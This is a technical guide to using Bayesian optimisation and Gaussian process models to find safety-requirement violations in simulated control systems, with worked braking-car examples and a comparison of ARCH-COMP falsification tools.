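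Shahrooei and colleagues used entropy search in both their 2022 and 2024 tests. It is harder to compute than the other functions. Frazier explains that the entropy of the minimum's location has no exact formula, so the program must approximate it for many possible results of each candidate run and then find the best candidate. A variant that takes less computation, max-value entropy search, measures information about the lowest value of ρ instead of its location. Frazier thinks entropy search helps most in less standard problems, including those with several simulators, where a run on one can give information about another.

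### Matching the score to the aim

A tester who needs one failure should start with the probability that the margin falls below zero, since this estimates the chance that the next run will fail. While every predicted margin is positive, this score also rises with uncertainty, so the search doesn't simply stay near the lowest margin found so far.

After the first failure, always choosing the setting with the highest probability of failing would produce near-copies of that failure. Once the model predicts negative values, greater certainty raises the probability of failing, and the settings where failure is most certain are right next to the known one.

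Expected improvement and the lower confidence bound are better for finding the worst failure, because they keep searching for lower values of ρ after it has turned negative. Entropy search also works for this aim, but it is less suitable when a tester needs only one failure, because it can use runs to locate the minimum when any negative value would be enough.

Collecting many different failures requires some randomness. In *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017) spread candidate settings evenly over the space at each step, compute each one's probability of failing, and draw the next setting to run at random in proportion to that probability. Because the candidates cover the whole space, a large failing region gets many runs in different places. The search stops when it has found as many counterexamples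 as the tester asked for or the budget runs out.

Ramezani and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the next simulation: the lower confidence bound, a version of the probability of improvement, and Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the model and runs the setting where that function is lowest. The choice of rule noticeably changed the number of simulations needed on some benchmark problems but not on others. A tester without a strong reason to prefer one rule can choose based on the aim of the search and spend the remaining effort on checking the model.

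### The loop

1. Choose the initial settings so that they spread over the allowed ranges, and simulate them. If one fails and a single failure is enough, stop.
2. Fit the GP to all the results so far, including its length scales.
3. Compute the acquisition function from the model and find the setting with the best score.
4. Simulate that setting and compute its robustness.
5. Add the result to the data. If ρ is negative, record a counterexample.
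6. Stop if there are enough counterexamples or the budget is spent. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 3 is itself an optimisation problem, but it needs no simulator runs, so the program can evaluate thousands of settings. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting from many random settings and improving each one, or using a global search method that needs no gradients.

Ghosh and colleagues also give a rule for ending the search when no failure has been found. If the lower confidence bound is above zero everywhere, the controller is safe with a stated probability. This guarantee requires a large enough β, and choosing one requires a known limit on how complicated ρ can be, as measured by the kernel. Testers with a black-box simulator seldom know such a limit.

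### Initial runs, kernel, refitting and budget

The initial runs should be spread out. Frazier says they are often drawn uniformly at random. Another option is Latin hypercube sampling, which Silvetti and colleagues use to generate their candidates. It divides each parameter's range into as many equal slices as there are points and puts exactly one point in each slice, so the points cover the whole of each range.

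The number of initial runs depends on how much the model has to learn from them. Ghosh and colleagues started with five random runs in a problem with one parameter. Five would be very few for the seven-parameter cart-pole test, where a kernel with a separate length scale for each parameter requires estimating seven length scales and a prior standard deviation. In easy problems, such as the braking car, the initial runs may already find a failure and end the search.

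Shahrooei and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel, which assumes that ρ is very smooth. The Matérn family, the other common option in Frazier's tutorial, has an additional parameter that allows rougher functions. Learned controllers often produce rough robustness functions, so a Matérn kernel is a sensible first choice. Silvetti and colleagues report better results with a neural network kernel than with the squared exponential. They tested this only on their own problems, so comparing two kernels on the initial runs is better than copying their choice. Predicting each run from the others is enough for this comparison and needs no extra simulation.

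The program normally estimates the length scales by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed results most probable. With little data, this can give absurd values. Frazier's remedy is to state in advance which length scales are plausible, then choose values by weighing both that statement and the data. Averaging the predictions over many plausible length scales is more thorough but takes more computation. Silvetti and colleagues retrain the model after every run, which is practical when a simulation takes minutes.

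Frazier describes Bayesian optimisation as a method for up to a few hundred runs, typically with no more than 20 parameters and a continuous function. Published falsification tests stay within that number of runs: Ghosh and colleagues allowed 200 to 250 per search, while Shahrooei and colleagues allowed 25 to 30 in 2022 and 200 in 2024. At ten minutes per run, 200 runs take about 33 hours. Since 200 random runs have a 95% chance of finding a failure that fills 1.5% of the parameter space, the model is most useful when failures fill a smaller share.

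### Checking the model during the search

A review in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) objects that methods of this kind rest on numerous assumptions about the process they model. The objection is fair, and *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also says that the method's success depends on the true function belonging to the family that the GP describes. The tester can check this assumption during the search. Before each run, the program stores the predicted mean and standard deviation, and afterwards it computes how many standard deviations the result lies from the mean. If the model is right, about 95% of results lie within two standard deviations, and three or more results in ten runs would fall outside that range only about 1% of the time. Seeing that many is a good reason to stop and look at the model.

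The length scale is the first thing to check. If the braking model had a length scale of 1 m/s instead of 5, its prediction at 25 m/s would be 0 with a standard deviation of 20, the same as before any run. The search would have no trend to follow and would only fill the gaps between runs. Predictions that return to the prior mean a short distance from every run are a sign that the length scale is too short.

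A length scale of 20 m/s causes the opposite problem. The prediction at 25 m/s becomes −10.7, which is closer to the true −15.6, but the standard deviation shrinks to 1.7, so the true value is 2.9 standard deviations away. This overconfidence matters most where the model predicts a safe result, because the search then never tests that point. A run of large prediction errors is the sign of this problem, and limiting the length scale to plausible values usually helps.

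### When a learned policy switches action

The usual kernels describe continuous functions, but a learned controller can make the robustness jump, and no choice of length scale fixes this. Many learned controllers choose from a short list of actions. The policies that Shahrooei and colleagues tested push a cart left or right, fire one or none of a lunar lander's three engines, or pick one of five driving manoeuvres. Such a policy typically scores each action and takes the highest-scoring one. If two scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in the starting position can reverse their order, and the rest of the run may then go quite differently, which makes the robustness jump at that point.

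Suppose the braking car gets a learned controller that waits 1.5 seconds before braking if the car approaches at less than 18 m/s, and 0.5 seconds otherwise. At friction 0.6, the controller stops the car safely at 15 and 20 m/s, with margins of 8.4 and 6.0 m, but fails between 17 and 18 m/s. The margin jumps from −4.5 m just below 18 m/s to +13.5 m at 18 m/s.

The model in the worked example, fitted to those two safe runs, predicts a margin of 7.9 m at 17.5 m/s, with a standard deviation of 3.5 m. The bound two standard deviations below the mean is +0.9 m, but the true margin is −2.3 m. A search that relies on this bound would treat 17.5 m/s as safe, test other speeds instead, and miss the only failure caused by a fault in the learned policy.

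Ghosh and colleagues show that even a kink, which is milder than a jump, can mislead the search. They minimised the larger of sin(w) + 0.65 and cos(w) + 0.65 for w between 0 and 10. The minimum is at a kink, slightly below zero, and the function is negative over only 1.6% of the range. With one GP for the whole function, the search took more than 35 steps to settle on the minimum, and in 5 of 15 repetitions it never did. In one example they plot, the true minimum lay outside the model's 95% band and the search settled on a safe point.

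In their test of a learned controller for the underpowered car on a hill, Bayesian optimisation with a single GP found fewer counterexamples than random sampling, but its worst failures were much more severe, with an average robustness of −0.39 against −0.04. The search was still useful despite the poor model, so the number of failures alone was misleading. A separate GP for each condition did better on both measures.

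That remedy works for kinks that come from combining conditions, but not when the policy itself switches, because the value of a single condition can then jump. Ramezani and colleagues note that ordinary Bayesian optimisation struggles with discontinuities and large flat regions, so they fit the model only in a small region around the best setting so far. A simpler precaution is to use some of the runs, perhaps one in five, to test random settings. These runs can land in regions where the model wrongly predicts no failures.

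Jumps show up as pairs of close settings with very different results. Fitting the model to such pairs may make the length scale drop suddenly, or make the estimated noise rise even though the simulator is deterministic. The tester can then log the controller's actions in both runs and find where they diverge. If a switch of action separates a pass from a failure, the engineers can also see which decision to correct.

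### Many copies of one failure

A search for the minimum concentrates its runs around the lowest point. For the braking car, this point is at a speed of 25 m/s and a friction of 0.3, where no controller could prevent the collision. The failures that the half-second delay causes have margins much closer to zero, so a search may find the minimum without ever finding them.

The distance between counterexamples is a better indication of how many separate failures a search has found than the number of counterexamples, which also rises when the search keeps returning to the same failure. Ghosh and colleagues, and Shahrooei and colleagues in 2022, compare methods by that number. If most of the counterexamples lie within one length scale of each other, they are probably one failure. The tester can exclude candidates within that distance of a known failure, or switch to the random draw of Silvetti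 and colleagues. Grouping the results by which condition failed, and when, also helps to distinguish separate problems.

### The cost of the model itself

Fitting a GP means solving a system of equations, one for each run. The standard calculation takes about n³/3 operations for n runs, so doubling the runs makes it take about eight times as long. On a processor that performs 10 billion operations a second, it takes under a thousandth of a second for 200 runs and 33 seconds for 10,000. Estimating the length scales can require a hundred such calculations, or almost an hour for each new run when there are already 10,000.

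When each simulation takes minutes, the time spent on the model is negligible over the first few hundred runs. The tester can time steps 2 and 3 of the loop separately from the simulation. If they take longer than the simulation, it is worth refitting the length scales less often or changing the model. *Causal Discovery via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) lists random forests, Bayesian linear regression and Bayesian neural networks as replacements that handle large numbers of runs better. But a tester who can do 10,000 runs probably has a fast simulator, and random sampling may then be enough.

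## Requirements with several conditions and environments with many parameters

A single GP works best when ρ is smooth and depends on only a few parameters. Many requirements combine several conditions with "and" or "or", which puts kinks in ρ, and many environments have far more parameters than the braking car's two. Testers can handle the kinks by modelling each condition separately, which takes no extra simulator runs. Having many parameters is harder to handle, and the best remedy depends on what the tester knows about the system.

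### How a minimum can hide a trend

Suppose the braking car must also never slow down by more than 8 m/s², so that the driver behind has time to react. Its controller brakes as hard as the road allows, so the deceleration is 9.81f. A slippery road now threatens the first condition and a dry road threatens the second. To make the two margins comparable, the tester divides each by its limit:

μ₁ = (50 − stopping distance) / 50

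μ₂ = (8 − 9.81f) / 8

ρ = min(μ₁, μ₂)

Two runs at 18 m/s give these values:

| Friction | μ₁ (stopping) | μ₂ (deceleration) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The two values of ρ are almost equal, so a GP for ρ has almost no trend to fit. With a prior mean of zero, a prior standard deviation of 0.4 and a length scale of 0.2, it predicts 0.08 at friction 0.3 and 0.06 at friction 0.9, but both settings fail, with robustness −0.28 and −0.10. The separate margins do have clear trends, because μ₁ falls as the road gets more slippery and μ₂ falls as it gets drier. The simulator already provides both margins, but taking their minimum discards these trends.

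### One model per condition

Ghosh and colleagues keep the information by giving each predicate its own GP. Their search works like this:

1. Rewrite the requirement so that it contains only "and" and "or", with any "not" attached directly to a predicate.
2. Draw it as a tree, with the predicates as leaves, a minimum at each "and" and a maximum at each "or".
3. After each run, record the value of every predicate and update its GP.
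4. For each candidate setting, compute a lower bound for every predicate, lᵢ(e) = mᵢ(e) − β sᵢ(e).
5. Pass the bounds up the tree, keeping the smallest at each "and" and the largest at each "or".
6. Simulate the setting where the bound at the top of the tree is lowest.

For the first step, they give the example "if A or B, then C or D". This is equivalent to "neither A nor B, or else C or D", so the tree computes

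max(min(−μ_A, −μ_B), max(μ_C, μ_D))

The "not" has to move down to the predicates because changing a value's sign turns its lower bound into an upper bound. The combined bound is valid because raising an input to a minimum or maximum can never lower the result, so if every predicate is above its own bound, ρ is above the combined bound.

For the braking car at 18 m/s, with β = 2 and the same GP settings for both margins, the bounds are:

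| Friction | Bound on μ₁ | Bound on μ₂ | Combined by "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.59 | −0.32 | −0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | −0.36 | −0.62 | −0.62 |

The next run is therefore at friction 0.9, where the car brakes too hard. A single GP for ρ would also have led to 0.9, but only because its prediction there was uncertain. The separate model for μ₂ correctly predicts a negative margin there.

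The tester still has to scale the margins. If one were in metres and the other in m/s², the uncertainty about the stopping distance would decide nearly every choice. The method also leaves some kinks. Each predicate describes a whole run, so it includes the minimum over time in an "always" condition, and a kink can appear wherever a different moment becomes the worst one. The jumps caused by a policy switching action also remain.

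### How much separate models helped

In the sine and cosine problem, separate GPs settled on the minimum in about five steps in all 15 repetitions, while a single GP was slow and sometimes never settled on it. This is close to an ideal case, because sine and cosine are smooth functions that a GP models easily.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested two tasks with learned controllers, repeating each search ten times with 200 runs. In the first, a simulated robot arm reaches for a target. There were six environment parameters, two each for the target's position and for small disturbances to the arm's position and velocity. A run was safe if the arm reached the target or if it didn't rotate unnecessarily. Separate GPs consistently found more counterexamples than a single GP, and random sampling found none in three of the ten repetitions. The worst failures found with separate GPs were only slightly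 more severe than those found with a single GP, with an average robustness of −0.128 compared with −0.121.

The difference was much larger for the underpowered car on a hill, a task with five parameters. There, a single GP found fewer counterexamples than random sampling. Separate GPs found many times more, and their worst failures averaged −0.54 instead of −0.39. With a controller trained by a different method, a single GP found about as many counterexamples as random sampling, and separate GPs again did best.

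The difference in severity on the hill is better evidence than the counts of counterexamples, which can include many copies of one failure. These tests are a good reason to use separate models whenever a requirement has several conditions. The extra models need some computing time but no additional simulator runs, because one run gives the value of every predicate.

### Searching for any one of several violations

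Testers often join separate requirements with "and" so that one search can cover them all. Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos explain in *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements* (2021) that this saves time because a run can take minutes to hours, while computing another margin from the same run is fast. Their method, minBO, also fits one GP per condition, but it chooses runs by expected improvement.

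For each condition, minBO finds the setting with the highest expected improvement over the lowest margin seen so far in any condition. It then simulates the best of these settings and updates all the models. In a small example with three functions of one variable, after four runs, ordinary Bayesian optimisation would test 0.40 next, while minBO would test 0.67, which is closer to the true minimum at 0.72.

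Mathesen and colleagues compared the two methods on invented functions and two simulated systems, repeating each test 50 times. The first system was an F-16 autopilot that takes over to avoid hitting the ground. Over 15 seconds, it had to keep the aircraft above the ground, switch itself off, and leave the aircraft with a steady roll and pitch. The second was the automatic transmission model with three speed limits that apply only while the engine speed stays low.

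| Test | Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | minBO |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function, 2 parameters: distance above the true minimum | 6.34 | 0.41 |
| Invented function, 3 parameters: distance above the true minimum | 6.67 | 3.68 |
| F-16: searches that found a failure | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| F-16: average runs in successful searches | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| Transmission: searches that found a failure | 49 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
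| Transmission: average runs in successful searches | 65.8 | 68.7 |

The F-16 averages understate the benefit because they leave out the 12 searches in which ordinary Bayesian optimisation found nothing in 300 runs. On the transmission, minBO made no real difference. Mathesen and colleagues attribute this contrast to the scale of the margins, which differ greatly in size on the F-16 but are all similar on the transmission. They also note that one condition can hide another even after scaling, as in the braking example above.

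With dozens of conditions, fitting a GP to each one after every run becomes slow. *Inside the Box* (Khandait, 2022) fits GPs to only a few. A classifier first learns from the completed runs which condition is likely to have the lowest margin at each setting. The program then fits GPs to the conditions that most often have the lowest margin, two of them in the tests. It adds up their expected improvements, weighting each by the estimated probability that its condition has the lowest margin at that setting.

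One test used a line of five cars in which the tester drives one car and the others follow automatically. Each of the four gaps between the cars had to stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds, and the input had 20 parameters. This method found a failure in all ten repetitions, after 211 runs on average. Random sampling found a failure in nine of the ten, after 801 runs on average if the repetition that found none is counted as 2,000 runs. Khandait did not compare the method with minBO, so it is unclear how much the classifier contributed.

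The guided search needed fewer runs but did not save time in this test. Simulation took only 21% of its total computing time, so the search took about as long as 1,000 simulations would have, and random sampling was probably faster. If each simulation took minutes, the time spent on the models would hardly matter and the guided search would be much faster than random sampling.

Khandait's method is available in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list ConBO-LS as that toolbox's Bayesian optimisation entry in the field's annual competition, and its name suggests that it grew out of this line of work. Testers can also share runs between requirements without Bayesian optimisation. For example, *Unified Search for Multi Requirement Falsification for Cyber Physical Systems* (2025) joins all the requirements with "and" and uses neural networks to generate the tests.

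A search of this kind can stop as soon as one condition fails, which leaves the others largely untested. The tester can remove the failed condition and continue. The earlier runs remain useful because the program records each condition's margin separately.

### Why many parameters are difficult

A GP predicts the outcome of an untried setting from completed runs nearby, but in a space with many dimensions there are hardly any nearby runs. Suppose each parameter ranges from 0 to 1. Two random values of one parameter have an average squared difference of 1/6, so for D parameters the squared distance between two random settings is typically about D/6. With the squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.5, the correlation at this distance is exp(−D/3).

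| Parameters | Correlation at length scale 0.5 | Length scale that keeps the correlation at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.5 |

With 20 parameters and a length scale of 0.5, the result of one run gives almost no information about the result of another, and the search does little more than fill gaps. A simple remedy, shown in the last column, is to start with longer length scales that grow with the square root of the number of parameters, and let the data shorten them where necessary. A length scale of 3.5 is longer than the whole range of a parameter, so using one amounts to assuming that no single parameter changes ρ very much. This assumption is reasonable for 100 sensor readings that each have a small effect, but poor if two parameters out of 100 determine ρ.

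Ramezani and colleagues put the limit at about 10 parameters for searches that use one GP and a confidence bound, and Frazier puts it at about 20 for Bayesian optimisation in general. Neither limit is strict, as Ghosh and colleagues showed in their braking test, which had 100 sensor readings as parameters. They compared 250 runs of Bayesian optimisation with 250 random runs and repeated the comparison ten times. Bayesian optimisation on all 100 parameters found the most counterexamples, and random sampling found the fewest.

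The failures were small. The worst counterexamples averaged about 14 mm past the obstacle with Bayesian optimisation and 7 mm with random sampling. The test shows that a model can be useful with 100 parameters, but the controller was a simple formula and the requirement had a single condition. A learned controller may respond to its inputs much less smoothly.

Before choosing a special method, it is worth removing parameters that cannot affect the requirement, such as four of the ten in the automatic transmission example.

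### Searching a random slice of the space

In 2017 Deshmukh and colleagues used random embeddings for systems with many inputs. The program searches over a short list of k numbers, z, and converts it into a full setting of D parameters:

e = clip(Az)

Here A is a D × k matrix of random numbers that stays fixed throughout the search, so each parameter is a randomly weighted sum of the numbers in z. Parameters are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and the clip function replaces any value outside this range with the nearest limit. The GP models ρ as a function of z, so with k = 5 its input has five dimensions even if the simulator takes 100 parameters.

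Searching over a few random mixtures of the parameters can work when only a few combinations of them matter. For instance, if the robustness depends only on the average of 100 sensor readings, the search can raise or lower that average. But if a failure requires one particular reading to be high and the next to be low, the slice being searched may not contain any such setting, in which case more runs will not find the failure.

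Ramezani and colleagues criticise the method for testing the limits of the ranges too often. Suppose there are 100 parameters and k = 5, the entries of A are standard normal, and each number in z is drawn uniformly between −√5 and √5. Clipping then puts about 70% of the parameters at one of their limits. This can help by accident when failures lie at the limits, but it leaves most of the interior untested.

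The tester also has to choose k, and there is no good rule for this. According to Ramezani and colleagues, the 2017 results were comparable with those of CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, but the embeddings differed from one example to the next and it was unclear which was best. Two later variants construct the embedding differently. HeSBO assigns the parameters by hashing, while ALEBO changes the kernel and how it draws the random matrix. Ramezani and colleagues say both still depend heavily on choosing the right k.

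Ghosh and colleagues tried random embeddings in their 100-parameter braking test. The search found fewer counterexamples the more they compressed the space, although it still found more than random sampling. A likely reason for the decline is that every sensor reading affects the car, so a few combinations of parameters cannot represent the worst sequences of errors.

### Searching one region at a time

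TuRBO, short for trust region Bayesian optimisation, keeps all the parameters but limits each search to part of the space. This part, the trust region, is a box around the best setting found so far. A GP fitted in the box needs to describe ρ only there. The program chooses the next run inside the box and then adjusts the box according to the result. In the usual version:

1. If a run lowers the best robustness, the box moves to the new best setting.
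2. After several improvements in a row, often three, the sides of the box double in length.
3. After a series of failures to improve, often as many as there are parameters, the sides halve.
4. When the box becomes very small, the program starts a new one elsewhere.

Under this rule, the search can use many runs before it leaves a region. Suppose the sides start at 0.8 of each parameter's range and the program restarts when they fall below 1/128. That takes seven halvings, so with 10 parameters and no improvements the search uses 70 runs in the region. With 100 parameters it would use 700, far more than most budgets for slow simulators allow. Shahrooei and colleagues describe TuRBO as using several regions, each with its own GP, which reduces the risk of using the whole budget in the wrong place.

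Khandait's local search adjusts its region by checking whether the model predicted the improvement correctly:

r = (actual drop in robustness) / (predicted drop in robustness)

In the tests, a ratio of 0.25 or less made the region smaller and left its centre unchanged. A ratio between 0.25 and 0.75 moved the centre to the new setting, and a higher ratio also made the region larger. Suppose the margin at the centre is 6 m and the model predicts 2 m at a new setting. If the simulator returns 5.5 m, the ratio is 0.5/4 = 0.125, and the region shrinks. If it returns 2.5 m, the ratio is 3.5/4 = 0.875, and the region moves and grows. This rule reacts after a single run, whereas TuRBO waits for several.

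Ramezani and colleagues, who use local models to cope with jumps and flat stretches, tested TuRBO on standard falsification problems. Local models significantly improved results on the difficult problems, where TuRBO also did better than traditional optimisation methods. Unlike a random embedding, TuRBO doesn't require the tester to guess how many dimensions matter.

Trust regions help less when low margins lead the search away from the failures. Khandait gives an example with only two parameters, which set the starting position of a system. The system follows different equations if it starts in a particular small square, which fills 0.25% of the space, and the failures start there. Runs from another area have low margins because they pass close to an unsafe region, but they never enter it and so never fail.

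In 50 repetitions of up to 300 runs each, a search with trust regions found a failure 11 times and random sampling found one 17 times. A version of the search that used the system's equations to look for starting positions near the unexplored square found one 39 times. A black-box simulator doesn't provide those equations, but a tester who knows that a controller has a rarely used mode can do something similar by choosing some of the initial runs to trigger that mode.

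### Using what an engineer already suspects

Engineers often have an idea of where a system might fail. πBO lets them express it as a probability density π(e), which is high where they expect failures. The program multiplies its usual acquisition function α(e) by this density:

score at run n = α(e) × π(e)^(β/n)

The constant β, which is unrelated to the β in the confidence bound, sets how strongly the engineer's opinion affects the score. The exponent shrinks as n grows, so the opinion matters less as the data accumulate. For example, if the density at a suspicious setting is ten times that at an ordinary one and β = 10, the suspicious setting's score is multiplied, relative to the ordinary setting's, by 10 at the tenth run, 1.6 at the fiftieth and 1.1 at the two-hundredth.

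Ramezani and colleagues say that corner points, where every parameter is at one of its limits, are likely to be counterexamples in many falsification problems. In the automatic transmission model, full throttle with no brake is such a point, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show that it takes the speed above 120 within 20 seconds. Although this is an obvious input to try, Khandait found no input that did so in ten searches of 2,000 random runs each. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation found one every time, after 106 runs on average.

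Ramezani and colleagues found prior knowledge especially useful when the number of simulations was small. This fits the formula, in which the prior has most of its influence in the early runs. They also cite a proof that πBO eventually converges at the normal rate whatever the prior. That guarantee helps less when a tester has 50 runs, because a wrong prior can waste a large share of them.

The density should be above zero everywhere. A setting with zero density always scores zero, so the search would never test it, even if the data strongly suggested a failure there. The formula also needs an acquisition function that is never negative, such as expected improvement or the probability of failing, because multiplying a negative score by a higher density would lower the score of a suspicious setting.

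A tester who suspects only a few specific settings does not need πBO, and can include those settings in the initial runs and then search as usual. With six parameters there are only 64 corners, so the tester may be able to try them all. With 20 there are more than a million, so a prior that favours the corners becomes more useful.

### Which method to choose

The tester can choose how many models to fit based on the number of conditions, and separately choose where to search based on the number of parameters. For example, a program can fit one GP per condition inside a trust region. The limits below are rough because they come from a few benchmark problems.

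| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| One condition | One GP |
| Several conditions joined by "and" or "or" | One GP per condition, combined in a tree |
| Several conditions joined only by "and" | The same tree, or minBO |
| Dozens of conditions joined by "and" | GPs only for the conditions most likely to be lowest |
| Up to about 10 parameters | Ordinary Bayesian optimisation over the whole space |
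| About 10 to 20 parameters | The same, with longer starting length scales, then trust regions if the search stalls |
| More than about 20 parameters | Trust regions, with some random runs elsewhere |
| Many parameters, of which only a few combinations matter | A search over those combinations if the tester knows them, otherwise a random embedding |
| A definite idea of where failures lie | Those settings as initial runs, or πBO if there are too many to try |

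## Choosing between Bayesian optimisation and other search methods

A yearly contest compares Bayesian optimisation with other search methods on the same problems. In the 2025 and 2026 results, Bayesian optimisation clearly beat random sampling on some requirements where failures are rare. Random sampling did just as well on many other requirements, and the best tools often needed far fewer runs than either method.

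### What each method learns from past runs

Random sampling learns nothing, but it has no model that could mislead it, and a tester can run all the settings in parallel.

Simulated annealing stores only its current setting and that setting's robustness. Evolutionary methods such as CMA-ES keep a group of settings and draw new ones around the best of them. Both need very little computation between runs, but neither predicts the robustness of untried settings.

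Tree search treats the problem as a series of choices and records which choices have led to low robustness. The tool ForeSee uses tree search to select which condition of a requirement to target, then uses CMA-ES to search for an input that violates that condition. ForeSee never compares the margins of different conditions, so it can avoid the scale problem.

Another group of tools learns a model of the system's dynamics, whereas Bayesian optimisation models the objective, which here is the robustness, as *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) explains. These tools can learn much more from each run. A 40-second run in steps of 0.01 seconds gives them 4,000 steps to learn from, but it gives a GP for the robustness only one number, or one per condition.

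FReaK is the most successful tool of this kind. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, describe the method behind it, which works like this:

1. Simulate the system and record the trajectory.
2. Fit a Koopman model, which describes the motion with linear equations by adding extra quantities computed from the system's state.
3. Compute the set of states that this model can reach, which is feasible because the equations are linear.
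4. Use an optimisation solver to find the trajectory in that set with the lowest robustness.
5. Run its starting state and input in the real simulator. If the requirement still holds, add the new data and return to step 2.

In *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*, Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025) call the fourth step the bottleneck, because the solver's work can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables.

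Learned models can take other forms. ARIsTEO searches a fast approximation of the simulator and checks any failures in the original simulator. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) uses short programs that implement linear controllers. CRLFal, new in 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that chooses the input piece by piece during the run.

Finally, a language model can propose inputs after reading the requirement and the results so far. Unlike the other methods, it can use the meaning of a name such as "throttle".

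### How the contest works

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems, and its falsification category has published reports since 2017. The latest is *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, July 2026). Each tool searches for a violation of each requirement ten times, with up to 1,500 simulations per search. The report gives the number of successful searches and the mean number of simulations they took.

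The mean number of runs needed to find a failure can mislead because it leaves out searches that found none. With free inputs on a magnet controller called NN, ARIsTEO succeeded in 3 of 10 searches, after 25.0 runs on average. Random sampling succeeded in all 10, after 38.6 runs on average. Including its seven unsuccessful searches of 1,500 runs each, ARIsTEO used 10,575 runs to find three failures, or 3,525 per failure. Success rates are therefore a better first comparison than means.

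Most problems have two versions. With free inputs, each team decides how to describe the input signal, including the number of control points. With fixed inputs, every team uses the same format, usually a signal that stays constant for a set time and then jumps. The choice of input format can matter more than the search method. Random sampling with free inputs found no failure of AT51, a requirement on gear changes in the automatic transmission model, in nine of ten searches. With fixed inputs, it found a failure in every search, after 20.5 runs on average. For NN, free inputs were easier. A tester whose search finds nothing should try another description of the input before replacing the search method.

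The teams run their tools on their own computers, so the report does not compare running times. The organisers check the submitted counterexamples where their software allows it. They do not name a winner, and Khandait and colleagues advise engineers to choose a tool that suits their needs.

### Bayesian optimisation beside random sampling

The contest's main Bayesian optimisation entry is ConBO-LS, part of the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox. It searches for violations of all a model's requirements together. Its developers submitted no new results in 2026, so the latest report repeats their 2025 figures.

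With free inputs, the 2026 report gives results for both ConBO-LS and random sampling on 18 requirements. Ranked by success rate and then by mean, random sampling did better on 12 and ConBO-LS on four, while neither succeeded on the other two. With fixed inputs, ConBO-LS did better on 14 of 22 requirements and random sampling on seven, while neither succeeded on the remaining one.

The fixed-input results are the fairer comparison, because the two entries probably described the input signal differently when inputs were free. On NN with free inputs, random sampling needed 38.6 runs on average, so 100 random points should find a failure about 93% of the time. ConBO-LS starts with 100 sampled points before its model chooses any runs, yet it needed more than 100 runs in at least half of its searches.

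Those 100 initial points also mean that many of the wins say nothing about the model. In 11 of the 22 fixed-input comparisons, ConBO-LS needed fewer than 100 runs on average, so most of its successes came before the GP had chosen anything. That leaves 11 requirements on which the model had a chance to make a difference. ConBO-LS did better on six of these, random sampling did better on four, and neither found a failure on one. These are some of the clearest cases, all with fixed inputs:

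| Requirement | Random sampling | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel control, AFC27 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, mean 101.8 |
| Pacemaker, PM | 6 of 10, mean 575.8 | 10 of 10, mean 201.0 |
| Five cars in a line, CCx | 6 of 10, mean 396.7 | 10 of 10, mean 244.2 |
| Transmission, AT6a | 10 of 10, mean 156.6 | 10 of 10, mean 304.5 |
| Transmission, AT6b | 10 of 10, mean 472.2 | 6 of 10, mean 782.2 |

On AFC27, after 100 initial points, the model typically found a failure with its first or second choice, whereas random sampling found none in 15,000 runs. Other tools needed fewer than ten runs on this benchmark, so most of the initial points were wasted. At ten minutes per run, those 100 points would take almost 17 hours.

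All four losses were on one family of transmission requirements. AT6b, for example, requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 50 for the first eight seconds. This mixes engine speed with vehicle speed, so the scale problem is a likely cause. The budget may be another, because ConBO-LS has 1,500 runs for all the requirements of a model together, while the other tools have 1,500 for each.

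AT1, the transmission's 120 speed limit, is further evidence that the budget matters. With free inputs, neither ConBO-LS nor random sampling ever found a violation, but Part-X, another method in the same toolbox, found one in all ten searches, after 34.9 runs on average. Part-X also uses GPs, but it fits them to separate parts of the space and treats each requirement on its own. It starts with 20 runs and needed more than that in at least half of its searches, so the models did contribute here, and a poor result for ConBO-LS does not always mean a poor result for Bayesian optimisation.

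### Controllers that contain a neural network

Two of the contest's models matter most for learned controllers. In the NN model, a neural network moves a levitating magnet to a position the tester can change during the run. The basic requirement is for the magnet to settle close to the new position soon after each change. A second version allows a larger error, which makes a violation harder to find. A third requirement, NNx, combines three conditions on how the magnet moves during the first three seconds. In the other model, SC, a recurrent neural network controls a steam condenser and must hold the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds.

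FReaK did not take part in 2026, so its results below come from *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Each entry gives the number of successful searches out of ten and the mean number of runs in those searches.

| Requirement and inputs | Random sampling | ConBO-LS | Best other tool in 2026 | FReaK in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN, free | 10 at 38.6 | 10 at 366.9 | ForeSee, 10 at 72.9 | 10 at 2.0 |
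| NN with larger error, free | Not tested | 0 | ForeSee, 9 at 326.1 | 10 at 30.9 |
| NNx, free | Not tested | 0 | None succeeded | 10 at 192.3 |
| SC, free | Not tested | 0 | None succeeded | 10 at 45.1 |
| NN, fixed | 10 at 277.2 | 10 at 75.9 | ATheNA, 10 at 52.9 | 10 at 37.2 |
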